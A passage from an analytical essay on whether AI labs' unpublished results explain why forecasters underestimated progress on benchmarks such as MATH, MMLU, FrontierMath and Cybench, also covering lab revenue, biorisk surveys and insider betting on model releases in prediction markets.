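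His remark at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 16 November 2023, the day before his dismissal, was more specific. He said he had been in the room four times in OpenAI's history when the company pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently within the last couple of weeks. Four times in eight years is rare enough to be informative if he kept to that standard. But he didn't say what had happened, so a listener could not have known whether to raise a forecast for mathematics, video generation or something else.

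Repeated reports add little evidence when they share a source. Three independent hints, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the chance from 20% to about 46%. But most of the dozens of outlets that covered Q*, including Fortune and BGR, repeated the same Reuters story, which relied on two anonymous sources. A forecaster who counted each article as new evidence would have overreacted.

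A leaked number can be much stronger evidence than a hint. Suppose that 30% of labs with an important method have a test score leak to the press, while 2% of labs without one are the subject of a false or misleading report of that kind. The likelihood ratio is 15, so a single report raises the chance that a lab has such a method from 20% to 79%, and the mean forecast from 18 points to about 42. The Strawberry report may have been evidence of this sort. These percentages are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones without a record of hints that includes those that came to nothing.

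### Hints from 2023 and what came of them

A list compiled today would tend to leave out hints that people have forgotten because nothing happened. To avoid this, the table below includes only dated statements from 2023 that The Decoder, BGR or Understanding AI mentioned in their coverage of Q*, before o1 existed. Each statement came from lab staff or from people claiming inside knowledge.

| Date in 2023 | Hint | Outcome |
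|---|---|---|
| June | Noam Brown writes that he will try to make the reasoning methods from his game-playing programs general, even if answers become 1,000 times slower and more costly | Right direction: o1 used more computation to answer |
| Mid-September | An anonymous account called Jimmy Apples claims that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) internally | False alarm: o1 was far from AGI a year later |
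| October | Shane Legg says that language models need to search through possible answers | Partly right: o1 tries alternatives, but within a chain of thought |
| Early November | Altman says that AGI will need another breakthrough as well as bigger models | Too vague to score |
| 16 November | Altman says that OpenAI pushed the frontier forward in the last couple of weeks | Fits Brown's dates, but Altman named no project |
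| 22–23 November | The Information and Reuters report that Q* solves mathematics problems | Right, if Q* became o1 |
| Late November | Altman calls the Q* story an "unfortunate leak" | Supports the story, but adds no details |

Altman repeated the Jimmy Apples rumour on Reddit, then edited his post to say that he was only playing along with a meme and that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment. The Decoder wondered whether the rumour referred to Q*. If Brown's dates are right, it came a month or more before the first conclusive results.

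Most of the hints pointed roughly the right way. But the three outlets chose them because they seemed to fit a breakthrough that had just been reported, and that breakthrough turned out to be real. Hints about projects that failed would not be in the table, so it can't supply the 60% in the likelihood example. The hints also revealed little about the size of the advance, and none would have helped a forecaster choose between 20% and 74% for the best AIME score of 2024.

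### Bets on model releases

Bettors stake money on their reading of such hints. Monthly trading on AI questions reached around $20 million in August 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025). A contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. If lab staff trade on what they know, the price should move towards the truth, and anyone can see it for free. Gizmodo notes that Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have courted people with inside information for this reason.

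Lab employees have probably used inside knowledge to bet on model releases, but the proof is incomplete. OpenAI dismissed an employee for insider trading on prediction markets but hasn't disclosed the trades, according to the part of Wired's report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, so the trades may not have concerned a model release. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, all on events related to OpenAI since March 2023. Several concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. The company looked for signs such as large bets from new accounts, but an outsider with a good guess could also have placed such bets.

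In another case, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using confidential data to win over $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on which people would top Google's list of searches for 2025 (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, 2026). The same account had earlier made more than $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (2026). If prosecutors are right about who ran the account, a Google employee made that money by betting on a Google model release. The charges CBS News describes don't cover the Gemini bets, and the engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

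Some successful bettors don't need inside contacts. Rishab Jain, a Harvard student interviewed for the Wall Street Journal story, searches the files inside Google's apps and its public code for changes that suggest a new Gemini model is coming. Google has to prepare many of its products before a model launches, and these preparations can be visible. A bettor who finds them is using public information that everyone else has missed, but the bet can look just like an insider's. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* also doubts that anyone at OpenAI would risk their job for the few thousand dollars that some accounts made betting on GPT-5.2.

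It is much less clear that insiders' bets have improved public forecasts. One large price movement reported around a model launch came from public information. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the day trader Foster McCoy noticed that others were misreading an online ranking of models. He bought contracts on Gemini being the best AI of the month at about 40 cents, and within hours the price had reached 87 cents. In the Google search case, the eventual winner's market odds were still slim when the engineer, who may already have known the answer, allegedly bet on him.

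Other traders can spread an insider's information by copying the bet. The best evidence comes from military markets. Hours before the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, a suspected insider bet on military action, and two other traders, one of them a bot, followed with $200,000 and $100,000, according to The Straits Times' *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*. Something similar may happen with AI. ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025) described several accounts that all bet on the same 16-day window for the launch. Readers could see this before the model came out, but they couldn't be sure the accounts belonged to insiders. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on measuring such leaks, finds that informed trading on these markets is significant but much harder to detect as it happens than afterwards.

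Insiders could also make the prices worse in the long run. Dubach cites the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who says that prediction markets need many uninformed participants to function. If those people keep losing to lab employees, they may leave, and the insiders will have nobody to bet against.

Even an accurate market price would have been of limited use to the forecasters who underestimated AI progress, because the bets were on when a product would launch, not how good it would be. The market on Gemini 3.0 attracted about $6 million in trades from 3,568 traders, according to Struct, which displays data from such markets. It paid out according to the date on which the public could use the model, and private testing didn't count. The suspicious bets also tend to come late. The accounts that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared less than two days before its launch, while survey respondents forecast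 a year ahead.

A prediction market on the best AIME score of 2024 would have been far more useful. If one had been open in November 2023, Brown and his colleagues could have bet based on their early results ten months before o1, and outsiders could have watched the price. OpenAI's policy now forbids its staff to make such bets.

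## Forecasts made before and after a hidden result became public

The *AI 2025 Forecasts* survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3's scores partway through, on 20 December. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Only the later group could read about o3's scores in the news, so comparing the two groups gives a rough idea of how much not knowing the scores affected the forecasts.

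The survey as a whole doesn't show a general tendency to underestimate AI:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Record given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
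| RE-Bench | about 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Combined revenue of three labs | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

Three of the seven medians were clearly too low, two were too high and two were nearly right. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and over a third of those answering each question did so. On average across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, which is close to what they should have achieved. (The OSWorld share may be out of date, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% after publishing its review.)

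The FrontierMath forecast looks excellent, but only because the table combines the two groups.

### FrontierMath before and after o3

The median forecast was about 11% before o3 and about 51% after it, compared with a final score of 40.7%. These medians are calculated from Epoch AI's statement that the early one was "around 30%" below the final score and the later one around 10% too high. Epoch AI must mean percentage points, because 30% below 40.7% in relative terms would be about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% had already passed the early median.

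The early group's forecasts were about 30 points too low and the later group's were about 10 points too high, so knowing o3's scores seems to have removed around two-thirds of the error.

The early group expected the record to rise by about 9 points over the year, from 2% to 11%. The later group expected a rise of 27 points from the new record of 24%. If it had expected the same 9-point rise as the early group, it would have forecast 33% and been about 8 points too low. The later respondents seem to have taken o3 both as a higher starting point and as a sign that progress was speeding up. They were right to expect a rise of more than 9 points, but the record rose by only 17. Epoch's review acknowledges the same mistake by its author, who thought in May 2025 that a forecast of 75% wasn't unreasonable.

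Part of the overestimate may come from comparing two different tests. OpenAI measured o3's score, but Epoch's own tests decided the outcome, and o3 scored at most 18.7% on them. Adding 27 points to that gives about 46%, which would halve the later group's error.

The 24% was partly a guess. OpenAI had reported about 25%, but the survey's rules excluded any result whose computing cost more than paying a human to do the same work, and OpenAI hadn't said what it spent. The organisers explained their estimate in the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market on the same question. They guessed the cost per problem at a low score and a high score, for both o3 and human mathematicians, then found the score at which the two costs were equal. They first put o3's high-end cost at $10,000 per problem, which gave 16%. When they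 lowered it to $1,200, they got 24%.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the two groups were different people, who chose when to answer. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher FrontierMath forecasts, so if o3 prompted more of them to take the survey, the later median would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. Several well-known researchers shared their forecasts, which may have influenced people who answered afterwards. The organisers also took several weeks to update the reference figures, so some later respondents may have seen the old ones.

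A change in who answered probably can't explain most of a 40-point increase, though. If the later respondents had been more optimistic overall, every forecast should have risen sharply. Binksmith and colleagues describe the later RE-Bench forecasts as generally more bullish, but the FrontierMath forecasts as much higher, and o3 had made its most dramatic gain on FrontierMath.

The results of one early respondent, Ajeya Cotra, support the same conclusion. Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, answered on 13 December, a week before OpenAI announced o3. In a later review for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Not knowing about o3 can explain that pattern, but a general reluctance to believe in fast progress can't.

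The same announcement seems to have led people to overpredict scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, when the previous record was 55%, and some respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they reach that level. Binksmith and colleagues later excluded the 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts and the survey allowed only one. By May 2025 the best score that counted was 70%. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, also started from 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the best score was 74.5%. Forecasters who learn a lab's result can still overpredict if they don't know how the lab obtained it.

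### The missing Cybench result

The organisers had missed the US government's 45% result for o1 on Cybench. NIST, the US standards agency, published it on 18 December in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. For the survey's first 18 days, the figure was private, known to the testers and to OpenAI, with whom the testers had shared their findings before o1's release on 5 December. It was public for the remaining month, when at least two-thirds of the people on the leaderboard answered, so for most respondents this was public information they missed.

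The organisers' figure of 35% had been correct when the survey opened. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published on 19 November, the best model solved 35% of tasks of the same kind.

The 45% score also met the survey's conditions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 made ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks and solved 18 at least once. Its average on a single attempt was 34.5%. The survey's rules, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, allowed up to ten attempts because human teams in these contests can usually submit more than one answer. A forecaster who saw only the single-attempt figure might have concluded that o1 hadn't raised the record.

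Knowing about the 45% result would probably have reduced the underestimate by no more than half. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, and the same rise from 45% gives 72%, still 10 points below the outcome. Some of that gap may reflect judgment errors, such as the widespread belief that labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Some may reflect information that was still private. When OpenAI announced o3 in December, it did not include results from its own set of professional-level hacking problems. It later published those results, in which o1 scored 23% and o3 scored 58%.

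Three staff members at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had the same public information as other respondents but predicted Cybench particularly well. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had answered before o3. But he and a colleague did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. Someone who expects fast progress everywhere will do well on the questions where it happens, so their success on Cybench isn't strong evidence that they understood hacking benchmarks better.

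### Splitting the revenue miss

Respondents did worst on revenue, where the largest share of their 80% ranges missed. Multiplying the error in the survey's outdated baseline by the error in expected growth gives the whole miss:

outcome / forecast = (true baseline / stated baseline) × (actual growth / expected growth)

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40)

1.90 ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

As ratios, the two errors were almost the same size. In dollars, the split depends on which error one corrects first. Correcting the baseline first removes 40% of the shortfall. Correcting growth first raises the forecast to $22.3 billion, and correcting the baseline then removes the remaining 56%.

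The 40% measures what the missing fact was worth, because it leaves the respondents' views on growth alone. It is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that everybody arrived at a forecast by multiplying the number they were given. Cotra did roughly that, and got $17 billion. Someone who reasoned in another way would have gained less from the correction. (Epoch's corrected baseline leaves out xAI, whose revenue was about $0.1 billion. Including it raises the share to about 43%.)

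Respondents could also have estimated the true baseline themselves. The $4.7 billion was the sum of $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, $1 billion that Anthropic expected to reach by the end of the year, and $0.1 billion for xAI in November. The survey's notes also included OpenAI's projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. If OpenAI's revenue had grown by a constant percentage each month from August 2024 and totaled $11.6 billion in 2025, its annualized revenue in December 2024 would have been about $5.6 billion. The true figure was about $5.5 billion.

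By December 2025, the same calculation gives about $21 billion for OpenAI alone, well above the median forecast for all three companies combined. Even with a constant dollar increase each month, OpenAI would have reached about $16.4 billion. Respondents may have distrusted the projection because companies tend to present optimistic ones. But they had a good public clue that both the baseline and their growth rates were too low, and the median forecast doesn't reflect it. So the baseline was outdated partly because respondents didn't use public information, even if the exact revenue figure was private.

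Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue in December with the year's total, which is much lower for a growing company. Cotra misread the question this way, and total revenue for 2025 was very close to her $17 billion forecast. She concluded that her number was still comparable because she had reached it by multiplying the survey's baseline. Epoch examined 33 written explanations and found nine that clearly used annualized revenue, two that clearly used the full-year total and 22 that were too vague to tell.

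Forecasters on another site also underestimated the total a few weeks later. Metaculus asked its users the same question from 9 to 17 February in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). The median forecast was $18.2 billion, but only nine people answered.

The revenue outcome is less precise than a benchmark score. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, when customers buy access through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full price. Adding the two companies' figures therefore mixes two accounting standards in both the baseline and the outcome. This would inflate apparent growth if Anthropic's share of the total rose during the year.

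### Virologists and an unmeasured ability

The forecast that was furthest off in time came from a survey on biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025 on when language models would reach various abilities. For one question, respondents predicted when an AI would beat the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in virology experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030.

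The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to find out how well human teams did, and found that o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. This mattered because the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the top team.

OpenAI had o3 during the survey and released it afterwards, but its staff couldn't have looked up the answer while the experts were being surveyed. The answer depended on both o3's score and the best human team's score, and the researchers ran the study of human teams only after seeing the forecasts. OpenAI's staff may have seen that o3 was good at biology, which would have been a useful clue.

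It is also unclear whether o3 was the first model to reach that level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the result for o3 but not how earlier public models compared with the top team. If o1 had already reached that level, the experts could have been wrong about a model that was on sale when they answered. According to the same page, some of the abilities in the survey arrived in the months afterwards. That suggests this one also arrived after the experts answered, but a test run in April can't show when a previously untested ability first appeared.

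This underestimate is therefore better explained by an unmeasured ability than by a hidden result. The respondents had little good evidence to work from. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, called the existing studies nascent and often speculative. In November, US government testers had found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below human experts on most sets of biology questions, but sometimes above them when it had software tools. In December they found that o1 performed about as well as the other models they tested.

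Weak evidence justifies a wide range of dates, including early ones, but the median can still fall after 2030. A respondent who gave a 20% chance to the next two years, for example, could have had a median in the 2030s. But most respondents gave dates later than the actual one, and their medians for most of the other abilities also fell between 2030 and 2040. They probably underestimated what existing models might do on tests that nobody had run. Reading a lab's internal documents might not have corrected that error of judgment.

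The AI 2025 survey included a related question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and the organisers counted it as having happened. Epoch found that many forecasters had doubted that models could invent truly new threats, which seems to have been right, but had also doubted that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training. In a safety document published before o3's release, OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of helping novices create *known* biological threats. Its staff presumably had some of that evidence before publication. However, one event happening after a 30% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. OpenAI also changed its rating system in April 2025, and because of this the organisers expected in May that they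 couldn't score the question.

New evidence can also lower people's estimates. A later experiment tested whether access to language models from mid-2025 improved people's skills in a real laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, then saw the experiment's results. Most then lowered their estimates slightly. This design is better than the o3 comparison because the same people gave forecasts before and after seeing the results. But they also saw each other's forecasts before their estimates converged, so the results may not explain the whole change.

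### The 2026 time-horizon forecast

A more recent survey gave its respondents a starting figure that private tests had already exceeded. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that each model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. This is the model's 80% time horizon. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public.

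In March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. It published the result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The median member of the public had forecast a shorter horizon for December than this model had already reached in March. The median expert had forecast an increase of 1.9 hours by the end of the year, and 1.6 hours of that increase had already occurred.

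If the experts had known about Mythos and still expected the record to grow 2.3-fold, they would have forecast about 7 hours instead of 3.4. They might not have kept that multiple, since part of the growth they expected over the rest of the year had already happened. Respondents who answered in the last three days could have seen METR's figure, but the published medians combine their answers with everyone else's. The forecast is for the end of December 2026, so nobody can score it yet, but a new record only slightly above the March result would exceed all three medians.

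The experts' median answers also imply that progress would slow abruptly after 2026, which not knowing the Mythos result doesn't explain. Going from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to their median of 3.4 by the end of 2026 means doubling roughly every seven months. Their median date for a model to have an even chance of reaching 8 hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only slightly more than one doubling, but the two medians allow at least three years for it. The superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028. Medians from separate questions needn't describe any one person's view, and some experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. But an expert who learned of the Mythos result and kept the same view of what would follow 2026 would still have expected progress to slow abruptly.

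## Whether the decisive result existed when the forecast was made

METR had tested Mythos before the expert panel began answering in April 2026, so a hidden result could have made the panel's forecasts for that year too low. Hidden results don't explain several better-known misses, because no lab had produced the decisive results when those forecasts were made.

### The dating test

The decisive result is the one that pushed the outcome past the forecast. Private information can explain the miss only if a lab already had that result, or a firm plan to produce it, on the day of the forecast. If the result had been published by then, the forecaster missed public information. If neither the result nor a firm plan existed yet, the forecaster could have allowed for it only by extending a trend or giving a wide range.

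Lead times limit how much staff could have known. Suppose a lab has its results ℓ months before the public does, and a forecaster looks H months ahead. On the day of the forecast, staff already have the results that the lab will publish in the next ℓ months, but not the later ones. If results come out at a steady rate, the share of them that staff already have is

ℓ / H

OpenAI's lead on o1 was about ten months. With that lead, staff would have known 83% of the results relevant to a one-year forecast but only 28% of those relevant to a three-year forecast. For the rest of the three years, they would have known only which directions the lab was pursuing.

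Hidden results matter to a forecast when they break the published trend. If hidden and published scores rise at the same constant rate, an outsider who extends the published trend gets the right answer, even though lab staff see the results earlier.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Questions over that range would help separate the labs' secrecy from other causes of error. If labs are ten months ahead of the public, the result that decides a six-month forecast would already exist when the forecast is made, while a 24-month forecast would also depend on the following 14 months of work. If forecasts fell further short as the horizon grew from ten months to 24, secrecy would be unlikely to explain the increase.

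The table shows the test applied to a contest that Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021, to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, and to a survey of AI experts in late 2025. For the tournament, it gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Question | Forecast date | Target date | Forecast | Outcome | First internal date | Could private information explain the miss? |
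|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest) | Aug–Sept 2021 | 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Unknown | At most a small part |
| MMLU (contest) | July–Aug 2022 | 30 June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | August 2022 | Yes, but other outsiders did well without it |
| MATH (tournament) | June–Oct 2022 | 2024 | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Occurred | August 2022 for GPT-4, later for the best systems | Partly |
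| MMLU (tournament) | June–Oct 2022 | 2024 | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Occurred | August 2022 for GPT-4 | Largely |
| QuALITY (tournament) | June–Oct 2022 | 2024 | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Occurred | Unknown | Unclear |
| Olympiad gold (tournament) | June–Oct 2022 | 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Occurred | Early 2025 for the method, July 2025 for the score | No, except through an early direction |
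| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (survey) | 20 Nov–20 Dec 2025 | 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | By 11 December 2025 | Yes, for those who answered early |

### The MATH contest and Minerva

Steinhardt's research group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Forecasters gave probability distributions for what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The contest ran from August to the end of September 2021. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to be 12.7% the following June.

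On 30 June 2022, the day the first questions resolved, Google released Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science, which scored 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%. If the questions had resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low.

Such a late reversal seems to be unusual. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reviewed another set of AI forecasts, which the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. He thought none of the misses looked like they were caused by a paper published just before the deadline.

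Google built Minerva by training PaLM, a very large language model, further on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working, and the researchers took the most common of many answers. Extra training on mathematics was an old idea, but Google's researchers published the other ingredients only after the contest had closed. Their paper on prompting models to write a chain of thought came out in January 2022, the one on taking the most common answer in March, and the one on PaLM in April. By May 2022 an attentive outsider could have combined them and expected a jump, but nobody outside Google could have done so in September 2021.

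Google's staff were only somewhat better placed. A paper published in January usually rests on experiments from the autumn, so while the contest was open, a few researchers may have seen early signs that chains of thought help with mathematics. But there is no evidence that anyone had a score near 50% on MATH, or a plan they expected to achieve it. Knowing the size of Google's next model wouldn't have helped much either. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* notes that the largest version of Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored about seven points higher than the one with 62 billion. The smaller version must therefore have scored around 43%, far above any forecast based on the old record.

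The forecasters could still have done better with what was public. One commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that researchers had reported results for only two models on MATH, without chains of thought or voting between answers. When so few people have tried a benchmark, the best score can rise a lot once someone works on it seriously. The commenter cited LAMBADA, a language benchmark whose best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Those numbers are almost the same as MATH's. The commenter acknowledged having hindsight, but thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance.

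Hypermind's software prevented forecasters from entering very wide ranges on some questions, but this explains little of the miss. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limits. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026 using software without such limits. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had been surprised that the contest's forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025.

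The same forecasters overestimated progress on another benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand inputs designed to fool them. They underestimated progress on video recognition somewhat and on MMLU by about 11 points. On MATH, they made an error of judgment by being too confident about a benchmark that few people had worked on. Hardly any of that error depends on what Google knew in September 2021.

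### A year later, with GPT-4 in training

The contest's second year is a better test of private information, because this time a model that would produce a decisive result was already in training. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 on 17 July 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 the following month and published its MMLU score of 86.4% in March 2023.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that this score fell at the 66th percentile of his distribution. Metaculus forecasters expected slightly more progress than he did and were slightly more accurate overall. The Hypermind median was 72.5% when he checked it that summer, and the outcome fell far outside Hypermind's final distribution.

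Hypermind's forecasters could have seen the problem without any help from OpenAI. Before the Hypermind question closed on 14 August, Steinhardt had pointed out in public that combining the methods of two published models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%. The Hypermind median for a year ahead was below what a lab could apparently have achieved at once with published methods. GPT-4's score would have removed the whole error, but forecasters who used the public evidence well had no need of it. (Some Metaculus users may have had inside knowledge, but Steinhardt gives public reasons for his own forecast.)

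On MATH, the best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained for "Let's Verify Step by Step". Steinhardt attributes the gain of about 18 points over Minerva roughly as follows:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Better balance of model size and data | 4 |
| Larger model | 5 |
| More training data | 2 |
| Training on the model's own correct solutions | 8 |
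| Less training on mathematical text | −1 |

The first three rows, totaling 11 points, come from GPT-4, which outsiders knew almost nothing about in July 2022. Yet Steinhardt's forecast was slightly too high, with the result at his 41st percentile. He had listed the improvements that some lab might make in the next year and estimated how many points each would add. This is a practical way to allow for hidden work because it doesn't require knowing which lab is making which improvement. However, he got some details wrong, such as forgetting that a new model would have more training data, and two forecasts are a small sample.

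### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

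*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

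Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the table an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Progress in one training method can raise several of these scores, so the outcomes aren't four separate surprises. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. General scepticism about technology therefore doesn't explain the low AI forecasts.

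Individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This suggests that even people who spent dozens of hours on a tournament could have used public data better. It isn't direct evidence about the AI questions, though, because the institute attributes the result partly to questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities.

#### MMLU: the result existed

The case that private information explains the underestimates is strongest for MMLU. GPT-4 finished training while the tournament was under way. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's post, said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public. Another reader replied that insider trading should be welcome on a prediction market because it improves the forecasts. A third objected that testers have promised the lab confidentiality. So at least one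 participant could probably have corrected the forecast but felt bound not to.

The MMLU record was about 68% in the summer of 2022. GPT-4 raised it to 86.4%, and OpenAI reported up to 92.3% for its o1 models in September 2024. GPT-4 accounts for about three-quarters of that rise, or more if the tournament scored a model from before o1. Superforecasters who had seen GPT-4's score in October 2022 would have had to raise their forecasts a great deal.

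The superforecasters' MMLU forecasts were also too low given the public evidence. In August 2023 the Metaculus median for 2024 was 90.2%, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance to a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which must therefore have been about 90%. In July 2022, without GPT-4's results, Steinhardt thought there was roughly a one-in-three chance of a score of 86.4% or more within a year. The superforecasters gave the 2024 outcome only a 7.2% chance.

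#### MATH: first a missed paper, then a new method

The superforecasters clearly missed public information in their first forecasts on MATH. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, although Google had just published Minerva's score of 50.3%. They were in effect 95% sure that the record would rise by less than five points in about two years. Minerva came out close to the forecasting deadline, so some people may not have had time to take it into account. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because more of them had heard about the result.

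Participants corrected this in the later rounds. One cited Steinhardt's first review as a warning not to underestimate progress again. By the end, the experts' median for 2024 was about 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The superforecasters had also raised their forecasts, but still gave the actual outcome only a 9.3% chance.

It is less clear whether the decisive result on MATH existed by October 2022. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024, which was o1's score. If the tournament counted o1, the result came from a method that first produced convincing results a year after the forecasts closed. But the experts' 95th percentile implies that they would have given that outcome a probability of only about 5%, and the institute reports 21.4%. This suggests that the tournament counted a weaker system, probably one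 based on GPT-4. Such a system would have combined a model that OpenAI already had in October 2022 with later mathematical training or prompting, so an insider would have known about part of the gain.

#### QuALITY and the Olympiad

The institute's summary doesn't identify the system that decided the outcome on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long passages. Experts gave that outcome a 43.5% chance, so their miss was the smallest of the four.

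The Olympiad forecasts were the furthest off, but no employee could have known the result in 2022 because it did not yet exist. The tournament closed almost 33 months before the 2025 contest, so a ten-month lead would have covered less than a third of the gap. The technique behind OpenAI's gold dates from about early 2025, and even o1's method had not yet produced convincing results when the tournament closed.

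### LiveCodeBench Pro

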